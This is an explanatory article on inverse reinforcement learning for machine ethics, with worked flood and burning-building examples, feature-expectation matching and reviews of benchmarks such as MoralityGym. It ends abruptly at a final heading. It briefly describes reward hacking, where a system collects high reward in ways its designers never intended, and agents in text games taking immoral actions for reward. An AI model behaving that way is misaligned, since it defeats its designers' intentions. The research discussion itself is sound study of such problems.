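# Learning different ethical choices from human demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning

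## Inverse reinforcement learning and moral exemplars

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's goals from a record of their behavior. Roboticists use it to let robots learn tasks by watching humans do them. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers in machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, have proposed using it to teach machines to make moral choices as well.

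People often disagree about ethical choices. Suppose that two volunteers, Anna and Ben, are each steering a rescue boat during a flood, and each has time for only one trip. One person is stranded on a nearby roof, and the boat is certain to get there. Three people are stranded farther away, and there is an even chance that the water will block the channel before the boat gets through. Anna goes to the near roof and Ben to the far one. Each might struggle to explain why, and a written rule based on either choice would soon fail in other cases. For example, "save the greater number" would send the boat toward three people even when it had almost no chance of reaching them. How could a machine learn to choose as Anna or Ben does without being given a rule?

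### Rewards and policies

Researchers usually begin by describing the situation as a Markov decision process, a decision problem made up of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent (the program or robot that decides), the chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. In the flood, "boat at the dock" and "boat in the channel" are states, and heading for one roof or the other is an action. "Markov" refers to the assumption, spelled out by Mabaso (2020) in *Robots are not ethical like people*, that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state, not on what came before it.

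A reward function gives each state or action a number. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest total reward over time, and a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In the notation of Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, the quantity to maximise comes to

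J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring.

Suppose each person rescued from the flood is worth 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going to the near roof earns 1 point immediately. The long trip earns nothing at the first step and then, with probability one half, 3 points at the second, so its value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35. An agent with this reward function makes the long trip, as Ben did. If the agent also loses 1 point for leaving behind a person it could certainly have saved, the value of the long trip drops to 0.35 and the agent goes to the near roof, as Anna did. Only the reward function differs between the two cases. The discount factor can also change the agent's choice. With γ at 0.6 and no penalty for leaving anybody behind, the long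 trip is worth 0.9, so the agent goes to the near roof.

Most problems are too large for this kind of calculation. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead finds a good policy by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts towards whatever brings the highest total in the long run. Kasenberg (2017), in the blog post *AI Ethics*, compares this to training a puppy and notes that deciding exactly what to reward is an art in both cases.

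### From behaviour back to the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the agent learns how to behave from it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the agent receives a description of the environment and a record of someone's behaviour, and searches for a reward function that would explain that behaviour. The person whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator. Once the agent has estimated the demonstrator's reward function, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute a policy that does well by that estimate. Researchers call the whole procedure apprenticeship learning when the goal is to perform as well as the demonstrator.

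Most IRL algorithms repeat two steps, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The algorithm adjusts its estimate of the reward function, then finds the best policy for that estimate, until the results settle. A single boat trip would not be enough to identify Anna's reward function, since a penalty for abandoning someone and a strong preference for quick results both fit what she did. This problem is called reward ambiguity. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so each IRL method needs a further criterion for choosing among them. One widely used method looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, which are the average totals of measured properties such as the number of people saved.

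Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to imitate somebody. It uses supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, without inferring a reward. The engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrator, picks a type of model (often a neural network), and fits it to match the recorded actions as closely as possible. The method is easy to apply and often works well. Its main weakness is that when a small error takes the model into a state that the demonstrator rarely or never visited, it has little or no relevant training data and makes a larger error.

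Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, and it can fail at junctions the expert never passed through. With IRL, the robot could instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for such roads in unfamiliar areas. The same difference appears in the flood example. Suppose that Ben's boat goes out again and the chance of getting through the channel is now three in ten. A clone that has recorded only "head for the far roof" may well set off again. An agent that has inferred a reward of 1 point per person recalculates, gets an expected 0.81 points for the long trip, and goes to the near roof instead.

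Ben himself might not turn to the near roof. The agent extended his choice to a new case by guessing his reasons, and if the guess is wrong, the extension will be wrong too, perhaps without any outward sign. Cloning can also be improved to handle new cases. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts for a while, the expert says what he or she would have done in each state the learner reached, and the engineer adds those answers to the training data. That works if the expert stays available, which is a lot to ask of someone whose moral choices are already on record.

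Another reason to prefer IRL, according to Kasenberg, is that a robot may be able to pursue the demonstrator's goals even when it cannot repeat the demonstrator's movements, for example because the demonstrator has legs and the robot has wheels.

### Why researchers proposed it for ethics

The two obvious ways to build an ethical machine are to give it rules or rewards, and both are hard. Rules require someone to encode the principles in advance, and Ghasemi and Crowley argue that the resulting systems are brittle in ambiguous or new cases. Rewards look more flexible. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) argued that reinforcement learning is general enough to serve as a theory of an idealised ethical agent, and they tried the idea on two toy dilemmas. But someone still has to set the rewards correctly. In The Gradient's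 *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would need to list every behaviour that matters and assign each a weight, including exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL would estimate those weights from human driving.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the IRL problem in 2000, wanted to recover the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). If that holds for moral conduct, a machine that recovered a good person's reward function would have something better than a list of that person's past acts. But Ng and Russell were writing about tasks, and it is far from obvious that being fair or kind is a task in the same sense as flying a helicopter.

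Another argument is that people weigh the same moral values differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation and adds that it is often hard to specify what a value means in a given setting in a form a computer can use. Surveys can help, but the paper argues that they need too much human moderation to scale. Its method instead uses demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action to learn how well each outcome serves each value and how much weight a particular agent gives each value. Anna and Ben could therefore agree about what counts as saving a life or abandoning someone, but give the values different weights. The method was tested in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.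 Simulated agents have tidier values than people do, so the results show that the method can work, but not how well it would work with human demonstrators.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, were early to question whether IRL could align a machine's values with human ones. They pointed out that ethical appraisal involves time and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise), which simple models of behaviour leave out. In Kasenberg's example, whether a tenant ought to pay rent today depends on whether the tenant has already paid this month. Standard IRL assumes that the reward depends only on the latest action and the states just before and after it, so an agent watching tenants could not learn this norm unless a designer had included "rent already paid" in the state. Adding the whole history to the state would make the problem impossible to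 compute. Kasenberg also objects that a reward function learned in one setting is tied to the states of that setting and does not transfer easily. It also consists of numbers, which may be very hard to read for a person checking what the robot has learned.

### Exemplars as demonstrators

Another difficulty is that people often behave badly, and a machine that learns from anyone will learn bad behavior too. One response is to choose the demonstrators. Exemplarism is a moral theory that explains moral concepts by pointing to admirable people, and Mabaso draws on it to propose that agents, including artificial ones, can develop moral character by following such people's example. In IRL terms, an exemplar is a demonstrator chosen because others admire their moral conduct.

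Exemplarism does not require IRL. Mabaso gave the example of Robo-teacher, a classroom robot that has to deal with a disruptive pupil, and set its rewards by hand instead of using an algorithm to infer them from what exemplary teachers do. The rewards reflect what such teachers would presumably value: −1 when the pupil is disruptive or angry, 0 when the pupil's mood is unclear, 1 when the pupil is quiet and 5 when the pupil is happy.

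Berberich and Diepold (2018) made an early proposal to combine IRL with moral exemplars in *The Virtuous Machine*. They drew on Aristotle's ethics, which centres on a person's character and holds that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular cases. They considered this a natural fit for machine learning, and saw two ways for a machine to acquire such wisdom. It could act, reflect on the results and improve, which is reinforcement learning, or it could observe morally excellent people and learn from them through IRL. With IRL, the machine estimates the reward function most likely to explain an exemplar's behaviour, then uses that estimate to learn a policy that resembles the exemplar's.

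Berberich and Diepold also saw this as a partial answer to reward hacking, in which a system collects a high reward in a way its designers never intended. Designers' moral intentions are informal, so any reward they write down only approximates them, and a capable system may exploit the difference. With IRL, the system estimates the reward from demonstrations, so designers do not have to write it down. This does not guarantee that the estimate is any closer to what the exemplar cared about, and a system could exploit a poor estimate just as it could a badly written reward.

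Data was the harder problem, because apprenticeship learning would need records of exemplars acting in many different realistic situations. Berberich and Diepold considered Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, but conceded that such sources are probably too small and describe situations too unlike today's. They suggested crowdsourcing a modern Plutarch instead, with many people recording their behaviour in a set of benchmark situations. This would replace the exemplars with ordinary people, who would not always act well, though Berberich and Diepold expected them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded. That may be so, but the record would then partly reflect how the contributors wished to appear, which makes it an odd foundation for learning what people value.

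Seven years later, Ghasemi and Crowley accept imperfect models from the outset. Their "virtuous models" can be human demonstrations, curated data or simple hand-made teachers, and they expect the agent to refine the rough moral direction these provide through further interaction with others. They class IRL with the approaches that judge actions by outcomes, not with virtue-based methods, and they worry that reducing many moral considerations to a single reward hides the trade-offs between them.

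### How many studies take this route

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed work that combines the two fields. They searched seven databases for papers that mention reinforcement learning together with any of eight terms, such as "machine ethics" and "value alignment", and included only journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024. The search returned 605 results. It is unclear how many of these they kept, because the introduction gives 62 and the description of the selection process gives 48.

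Seven of the remaining papers appear under "Inverse RL and variants", which is between 11 and 15 per cent, depending on which total is right. Thirteen appear under multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the designer usually adds an ethical reward to the reward for the main task. Some of the seven may not be about ethics. In one, a robot chef learns to cook meals its owner will like, and Vishwanath and colleagues remark that this looks more like learning preferences than learning ethics. In another, an agent plays Tetris in keeping with people's preferences about where the colours go.

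Work linking IRL to moral exemplars is rarer still. The review assigns four papers to virtue ethics, none of which are among its seven papers on IRL. Five of those seven fall under "human expert values". These labels are partly guesswork, since most of the papers do not state an ethical theory and the reviewers had to infer which one most influenced each algorithm. The review does not cite *The Virtuous Machine*, possibly because the search covered only formally published work.

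The count of IRL studies is also nearly three years old. Vishwanath and colleagues found that publications on reinforcement learning and ethics had risen since 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year they covered, so the number has very likely grown. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have since added one. Ghasemi and Crowley were still citing the 2024 review in December 2025.

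## Describing an ethical dilemma with states, actions and features

In the flood example, the states, the actions and the points for each rescue were given. In practice, a designer has to define them before an agent can learn from Anna or Ben, and doing so settles much of the moral content. The designer decides what the agent can observe, what it can do, when the episode (one run through the problem) ends, and which properties of the outcome count.

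In a second example, a rescue robot is inside a burning building. Three strangers are in one room, and a person the robot has promised to return to is in another. The robot has time to reach only one room, and the fire will damage it on the way to either. It can also leave immediately without damage, but then it saves nobody.

### Coding the rescue

The designer first defines the state, which must include everything the choice may depend on: the fire, the position of each person and the promise. The promise needs its own entry, as "rent already paid" did in Kasenberg's example.

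The three actions are to save the strangers, return to the one person, or leave. Each always succeeds, unlike Ben's boat trip. Each also ends the episode, so there is no discounting.

Finally, the features are the properties of an outcome that the reward function can use. This example has three: the number of people saved divided by three, whether the robot kept its promise, and whether the robot is undamaged. Saving the strangers gives (1, 0, 0), returning as promised gives (1/3, 1, 0), and leaving gives (0, 0, 1). Dividing by three keeps every feature between 0 and 1, as in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

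Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature, in the same order. The designer supplies φ, and the agent has to work out w from the demonstrations. The table gives the reward for each choice under two sets of weights.

| Choice | Features | Reward with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0) | Reward with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
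|---|---|---|---|
| Save the three strangers | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Return as promised | (1/3, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Leave at once | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A demonstrator with the first set of weights saves the strangers, and one with the second keeps the promise.

Using a weighted sum is a moral assumption. It makes the third life saved worth exactly as much as the first, and it lets enough of one good outweigh any amount of another. The model can fit someone who thinks otherwise only if the designer adds features.

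Choosing features is hard even for ordinary tasks. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggested features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. They remarked that a driver may really be maximising "personal happiness", which is very hard to compute from the positions of cars.

### What happens when a feature is missing

If the designer had left out the promise, the three outcomes would be (1, 0) for saving the strangers, (1/3, 0) for returning to the one person and (0, 1) for leaving. The agent would still see the demonstrator return to the one person. No reward function that values saving people can explain this choice, because the demonstrator could have saved three people in the other room with the same damage to the robot. The agent can explain it only by giving both features negative weights, such as −0.3 for people saved and −0.7 for an undamaged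 robot. Returning then earns the highest reward, −0.1, compared with −0.3 for saving the strangers and −0.7 for leaving. These weights treat saving people as bad and keeping the robot undamaged as worse. In another fire, where the agent could save one person or nobody and would be damaged either way, it would save nobody.

That error would at least be easy to notice. A less obvious one can occur when two people are in separate rooms and the robot has made a promise to only one of them. Without the promise feature, rescuing either person gives (1/3, 0), so an agent can break the promise by going to the wrong room and still match the demonstrator on every feature it has.

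Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose in this way. Their measure, the teaching risk, is

ρ = max ⟨w\*, v⟩

where w\* is the demonstrator's true weights, scaled to length 1, and v ranges over the differences in features, of length at most 1, that the learner cannot see. If the learner matches the demonstrator on everything it can see, the gap in true reward is at most ρ times the distance between their true feature totals. The weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) already have length 1, and only the promise is invisible, so ρ is 0.8. The two single rescues differ by (0, 1, 0), a distance of 1, and going to the wrong room costs the full 0.8.

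Even a perfect demonstration can mislead a learner that cannot observe all the relevant features. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best demonstrator goes to the right-hand end and stays near it, but the learner cannot distinguish this from going to the left-hand end. A demonstrator who stays around the middle is a safer teacher, because the worst policy the learner could confuse with that demonstration is less bad.

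They propose that the teacher supply missing features, starting with the ones that reduce the risk most. The teacher must then know the whole decision problem and what the learner can observe. In ethics, people must also be able to name what influenced their choices, and one reason for learning from Anna and Ben was that they might not be able to.

Small omissions do less harm. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the features capture the true reward except for some error, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in any state. Leaving out a promise causes a large error for someone who cares a great deal about promises. Some methods try to discover missing features, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this as a separate version of the IRL problem. But these methods can't discover the promise if the recorded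 states contain no trace of it.

People may also respond to a property that the designers never meant to count. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), human raters gave feedback to a self-driving-car agent that was supposed to follow utilitarian theory, which judges actions by their outcomes. The raters instead rewarded actions that looked heroic, and the agent learned to take them. Its accuracy by the utilitarian standard recovered once the human feedback was removed. The paper interprets this as the agent having learned ethics as people practise it. The agent learned from ratings rather than demonstrations, but an IRL agent with only outcome features would face a similar problem if its demonstrators cared about heroism.

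### Options the demonstrator did not have

The list of actions can also mislead an agent. Suppose the demonstrator returned to the one person because smoke hid the door to the strangers' room. An agent that assumes all three actions were available will conclude that the promise mattered more than two extra lives.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because the shopper has not noticed the cheaper ones, and a watching robot infers a taste for flashy packaging. They also ran simulations on four grids where the reward depended on avoiding lava and reaching a goal, varying which routes the simulated human could choose and which the robot believed were available. The median loss in performance was zero, so the mistake often did no harm. Losses were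 largest when only the robot knew about the best route and the human also had options the robot had not considered. In that condition, they could be ten times the maximum in the closest conditions.

In another test, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, so it took a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so its estimate of the reward was badly wrong. Real demonstrators in an emergency are likely to overlook options in the same way, and a record of their actions will not show which options they missed.

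### Burning Room and Cake or Death

In the rescue example, the robot can see the whole situation, and the only unknown is how the demonstrator weighs the features. In the two toy dilemmas in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, the state itself includes something the agent cannot see, such as what is right or what a person prefers. Both dilemmas are partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent has to estimate the full state from observations.

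In Cake or Death, a dilemma Abel and colleagues took from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, an agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking gives a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, killing gives 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else gives 0. The average reward is 0.5 for baking straight away, 1.5 for killing straight away, and 2 for asking first and then doing whichever is ethical, so the agent asks. If it had nobody to ask, it would kill, because the reward function has no penalty for killing people when killing is wrong.

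In Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The state consists of five yes-or-no facts: whether there is a fire, whether the robot is destroyed, whether the object is destroyed, whether the person values the robot more than the object, and whether the object has arrived safely. The robot can take a short route through the fire, take a long route around it, or ask what the person prefers, which deducts 0.5 points. Delivering the object earns 10 points by the short route and 6 by the long one. Losing the robot deducts 20 points if the person values it more than the object, and 5 if not. The fire destroys the robot with probability 0.7, and the object burns with probability 0.05 while the robot takes the long route.

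With no fire, the short route is clearly best. In a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7 and the short route at −11 or 6.5, depending on what the person prefers, and they conclude that the robot should ask first. Their figures do not quite support this, because if both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth 5.6 on average even without discounting, slightly less than taking the long route. The 6.5 also seems to assume that the object arrives even if the robot burns, while the −11 assumes that it does not. If the object were lost with the robot in both cases, the 6.5 would become −0.5, the long route would be better whatever the person preferred, and there would be no reason to ask.

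The designers set all of these rewards by hand and used no data on human behaviour in either problem. But Abel and colleagues suggested IRL as a realistic substitute for the "ask" action, so that a robot could learn the hidden preference by watching people.

### Driving simulators and role-playing games

*TrolleyMod v1.0* (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2018) adapts the open-source driving simulator CARLA to record people's choices in versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which of two groups a runaway vehicle hits. The participant sits in the driver's seat of a car that accelerates by itself and can only swerve left or right. There are people on both sides of the road, and invisible barriers can close off any escape. When the car hits someone, the program records the result and moves on to the next scenario. It stores each pedestrian's age, gender, group size and special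 traits such as pregnancy or disability, and a designer could use any of these as features.

The driver cannot brake, so a preference for braking will never appear in the data. The driver also has to decide fast, so a swerve may reflect which group the driver happened to see first. An IRL algorithm would wrongly infer a moral preference from that swerve, the same kind of mistake Freedman's robot made with the peanuts. Behzadan and colleagues reported no experiments with drivers. Applying IRL was first on their list of future work, and remained first in the conference version, *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019).

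The simulator was partly a response to the Moral Machine, a large online experiment that collected people's opinions on simple driving dilemmas. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used an adapted version in which participants decide whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve, with children, adults, elderly people and animals at risk. Participants judge what the car should do without having to steer it. Researchers have also recorded moral behaviour in a lower-stakes setting, an online game about sharing onions.

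Role-playing games offer longer dilemmas. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes scripted choices, where the developer writes each dilemma into the story, from systemic ones, where the dilemma emerges from a routine that the player repeats. Its main example of a systemic game is *Papers, Please*. The player is an immigration officer who earns a salary for checking documents correctly and needs the money for their family's food and heating. After about thirty entrants, a spy asks to be let in to help overthrow a corrupt government. Other illegal entrants offer bribes.

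In a simplified version, they propose three states (office, restaurant and home) and eight actions: allow or deny entry, feed the family or not, heat the home or not, and accept or reject a bribe. The choices about bribes would show honesty, and the choices about food and heat would show compassion. However, these states don't include how much money is left or whether a child is ill, so the agent could not learn to take a bribe only when the family is starving. A fuller version would have to add these facts, which would quickly increase the number of states.

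In the proposal for *Papers, Please*, the designer would specify how often the agent should act on each virtue, for example honesty 95 per cent of the time and loyalty 5 per cent. Training would push the agent towards that pattern while it also earned rewards. The proposal does not use human demonstrations, though the decisions of people who already play the game could serve as demonstrations. The paper reports no experiments.

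*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) recommends text-based adventure games as test environments because language can describe a wide range of ethical situations. An agent trained only to collect achievements in these games chooses the action with the highest expected reward, even if it is immoral, because the reward leaves out moral facts that the story's text may contain.

### MoralityGym

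*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of test problems in this group, with 98 variations on the trolley problem played on a grid. The agent observes the position and condition of people, animals, robots and trolleys, and the settings of levers and track switches. It can move in four directions, stay where it is, or interact, which pulls a lever or pushes whoever is next to it. An episode ends when all the trolleys have stopped and the agent has either reached its goal square or come to harm, or when time runs out.

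The reward covers only the task. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 if it is harmed, and receives a small penalty for each step. Rosen and colleagues score the agent's morality separately, using a ranked list of norms that they call a morality chain. The agent's policy receives a score between 0 and 1 on each norm. They weight the norms so that a small improvement on a higher norm, 0.01 in their example, counts for more than perfect performance on all the lower ones.

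In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever diverts it towards three others, and pushing a bystander onto the track stops it but kills the bystander. If the chain has two norms, with "do no personal harm" above "minimise harm", their weights are 200 and 1. Pushing the bystander then scores 0.004, pulling the lever 0.997 and doing nothing 0.995. With the order reversed, pushing scores 0.796, the lever 0.403 and doing nothing 0.005. The first chain ranks the three options as intended, but its scores for three deaths and five deaths differ by only 0.002, which would be easy to miss in an average.

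Rosen and colleagues tested four learning algorithms and a policy that acts at random. PPO, a standard algorithm, scored below the random policy in 12 of the 14 reported combinations of chain and scenario when trained on the task reward alone. A version of PPO that also lost reward for breaking norms was the best algorithm in every combination, with scores between 0.786 and 0.996. Two algorithms designed to keep moral costs below a limit did less well, and one often scored below the random policy.

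In the scenario where the best agent scored 0.996, even random play scored 0.955, perhaps because an agent moving at random rarely pushes anyone. The winning agent was also trained with penalties from the same chain that Rosen and colleagues used to score it. Its results show that an agent can follow norms when they are explicit in the training signal, but not that it can infer them from somebody's behaviour. All the players in these experiments were programs, so MoralityGym scores agents but supplies no demonstrations to learn from.

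Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that its strict ranking cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally strong. The ranking also excludes some ordinary moral views. In the burning building, a demonstrator with the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0) breaks the promise to save three strangers, by 0.6 to 0.5. With only two strangers, the same person would keep it, by 0.5 to 0.4. No ranking of the two norms produces both choices, because whichever norm ranks first determines the choice in both cases.

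## Matching the feature expectations of a demonstrator

After a designer chooses the features, the demonstrator's weights are still unknown. Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy whose average total for each feature matches the demonstrator's. Such a policy does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own weights, whatever they are, so the method does not need to find them.

### Average totals

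The feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state at step t. The result is a list with one number for each feature. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name "somewhat misleading", because it is short for expected, cumulative, discounted feature values.

In the flood, take two features: the number of people saved, and whether the boat leaves behind someone it could certainly have saved. With γ at 0.9, Anna's policy has feature expectations (1, 0) and Ben's has (1.35, 1). Multiplying these by weights of (1, 0) or (1, −1) gives the same values for the two trips as before, and the calculation works for any policy:

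V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the average. The agent can then compute a policy's value under any weights from the policy's feature expectations alone.

The agent cannot see the demonstrator's policy, so it estimates the feature expectations from recorded episodes. It adds up the discounted features in each episode and takes the average over all m episodes:

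μ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of episode i. If episodes have no natural end, the engineer cuts them off once discounting has made the remaining steps negligible. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, stopping after 44 steps with γ = 0.9 adds an error of at most 0.1.

The estimate depends on which episodes were recorded. Suppose a demonstrator in the burning building saves the three strangers half the time and keeps the promise half the time. The true feature expectations are (2/3, 1/2, 0), halfway between (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1, 0). If the demonstrator happened to save the strangers in six of ten recorded fires, the estimate would be (0.73, 0.4, 0), and an agent that matched it perfectly would save the strangers 60 per cent of the time.

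Lucky or unlucky outcomes can also mislead the agent. Suppose Ben heads for the far roof five times and gets through only once, although the true chance of getting through is one half. His estimated feature expectations are (0.54, 1), which no policy can produce. The mixture of policies that comes closest goes to the near roof about a quarter of the time, which Ben never did. A behavioural clone would have copied his five choices correctly.

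Averages also hide the reasons for a choice. Someone who makes equally many solemn and casual promises, and keeps only the solemn ones, keeps half of them. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each promise also keeps half on average. Unless the designer has added a feature for keeping solemn promises, the two have the same feature expectations, and an agent can match the first person's exactly by tossing a coin.

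### Why matching is enough

Suppose the agent finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of squared differences, written ‖·‖. The difference in value between the two policies is then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results never gives more than the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. The second inequality requires the weights to have Euclidean length at most 1. We can assume this because dividing all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which choices are best.

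The derivation doesn't depend on the direction of w, so the bound holds for every weight vector of that length. The bound also doesn't require the demonstrator to act optimally by their own weights. If the demonstrator often falls short, the agent will fall short by about the same amount.

Two policies can have equal value but very different feature expectations, so the reverse does not hold. With weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0), saving the strangers and keeping the promise are both worth 0.6, so always doing one has the same value as always doing the other, even though the choices differ. Matching feature expectations is stricter than matching value, which helps if the aim is to reproduce a person's choices.

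### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of their algorithm. In the first, called the max-margin method, the agent looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This requires special software for quadratic programming, a type of optimisation problem. The second version, the projection method, needs only simple arithmetic in its place:

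1. Start with any policy, compute its feature expectations, and call them μ̄.
2. Set the weights to the remaining gap, w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of the gap is at most ε.
3. Find the best policy π for the reward w · φ(s), and compute μ(π).
4. Move μ̄ along the straight line towards μ(π), to the point on that line closest to μ_E. Return to step 2.

The fraction of the way to move in step 4 is

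α = [(μ(π) − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄)] / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖²

Step 2 gives a positive weight to every feature the agent has less of than the demonstrator and a negative weight to every feature it has more of. Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. The feature expectations of the policy it finds lie at least as far in the direction of the gap as the demonstrator's, so moving μ̄ towards them always brings it closer to the demonstrator's.

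The point μ̄ usually belongs to a mixture of policies, not a single policy. To follow a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) adds a line to the algorithm that tracks the probability of picking each policy. Each update multiplies the old probabilities by 1 − α and gives the new policy probability α.

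### The rescue worked through

The burning building example has three deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Their feature expectations are (1, 0, 0) for saving the strangers, (1/3, 1, 0) for returning as promised and (0, 0, 1) for leaving. Here the agent starts with leaving.

If the demonstrator always keeps the promise, the first gap is (1/3, 1, −1). With this gap as the reward weights, returning is worth 1.11, saving the strangers 0.33 and leaving −1. The agent therefore chooses returning, takes a full step (α = 1) and matches the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator always saves the strangers, the gap is (1, 0, −1). Saving them is then the best policy, and the agent again matches the demonstrator after one update.

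The demonstrator who makes each choice half the time takes longer to match. The starting gap is (2/3, 1/2, −1), with a length of 1.30. The table shows the first three updates.

| Update | Weights used | Best policy | Mixture afterwards | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.50, −1.00) | Return as promised | Leave 18%, return 82% | 0.54 |
| 2 | (0.39, −0.32, −0.18) | Save the strangers | Leave 10%, return 43%, strangers 47% | 0.13 |
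| 3 | (0.05, 0.07, −0.10) | Return as promised | Leave 9%, return 48%, strangers 43% | 0.12 |

No deterministic policy matches this demonstrator's feature expectations. Always saving the strangers and always keeping the promise both miss them by 0.60. The same demonstrations could also come from two people who each act consistently. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* that when demonstrations come from several people, typically no deterministic policy matches them and the learner needs a randomised one.

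Although the gap is only 0.13, the mixture abandons everyone in one fire out of ten. If the demonstrator's weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0), the mixture's value is 0.54 and the demonstrator's is 0.60, so the difference is well within the bound. The bound limits only the difference in average value, so a policy can satisfy it and still, in rare cases, do something the demonstrator would never do.

The distance is also a poor measure of moral similarity. After the first update, the agent leaves everyone behind in 18 per cent of fires, yet its distance of 0.54 is smaller than the 0.60 of a robot that always saves the strangers. Most people would probably say the second robot is much more like the demonstrator. The straight-line distance gives a difference in robot damage the same weight as an equal difference in promises kept, and it depends on the scale the designer chooses for each feature.

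The third update also makes very little progress. The agent keeps alternating between the two rescues, and the share of leaving shrinks slowly because only adding other policies to the mix can reduce it. Getting the gap below 0.1 takes six updates.

Zahavy and colleagues explained this pattern by showing that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method from 1956. The feature expectations of all mixtures of policies form a shape with flat sides. Each of its corners is the feature expectations of a deterministic policy. In the rescue the shape is a triangle. In larger problems it has too many corners to list, since the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Frank–Wolfe avoids listing them by finding one useful corner at a time.

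A known variant also takes "away steps", which reduce the probability of a policy that is making the match worse. In the rescue example, this variant makes the same first two updates. Its third update reduces the probability of leaving to zero, which cuts the gap to 0.03, and its fourth produces an exact match. Zahavy and colleagues tested both versions on a five-by-five grid and in a simple driving simulator, averaging over ten runs. In both, the variant with away steps approached the demonstrator's feature expectations clearly faster.

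### What the designer gets at the end

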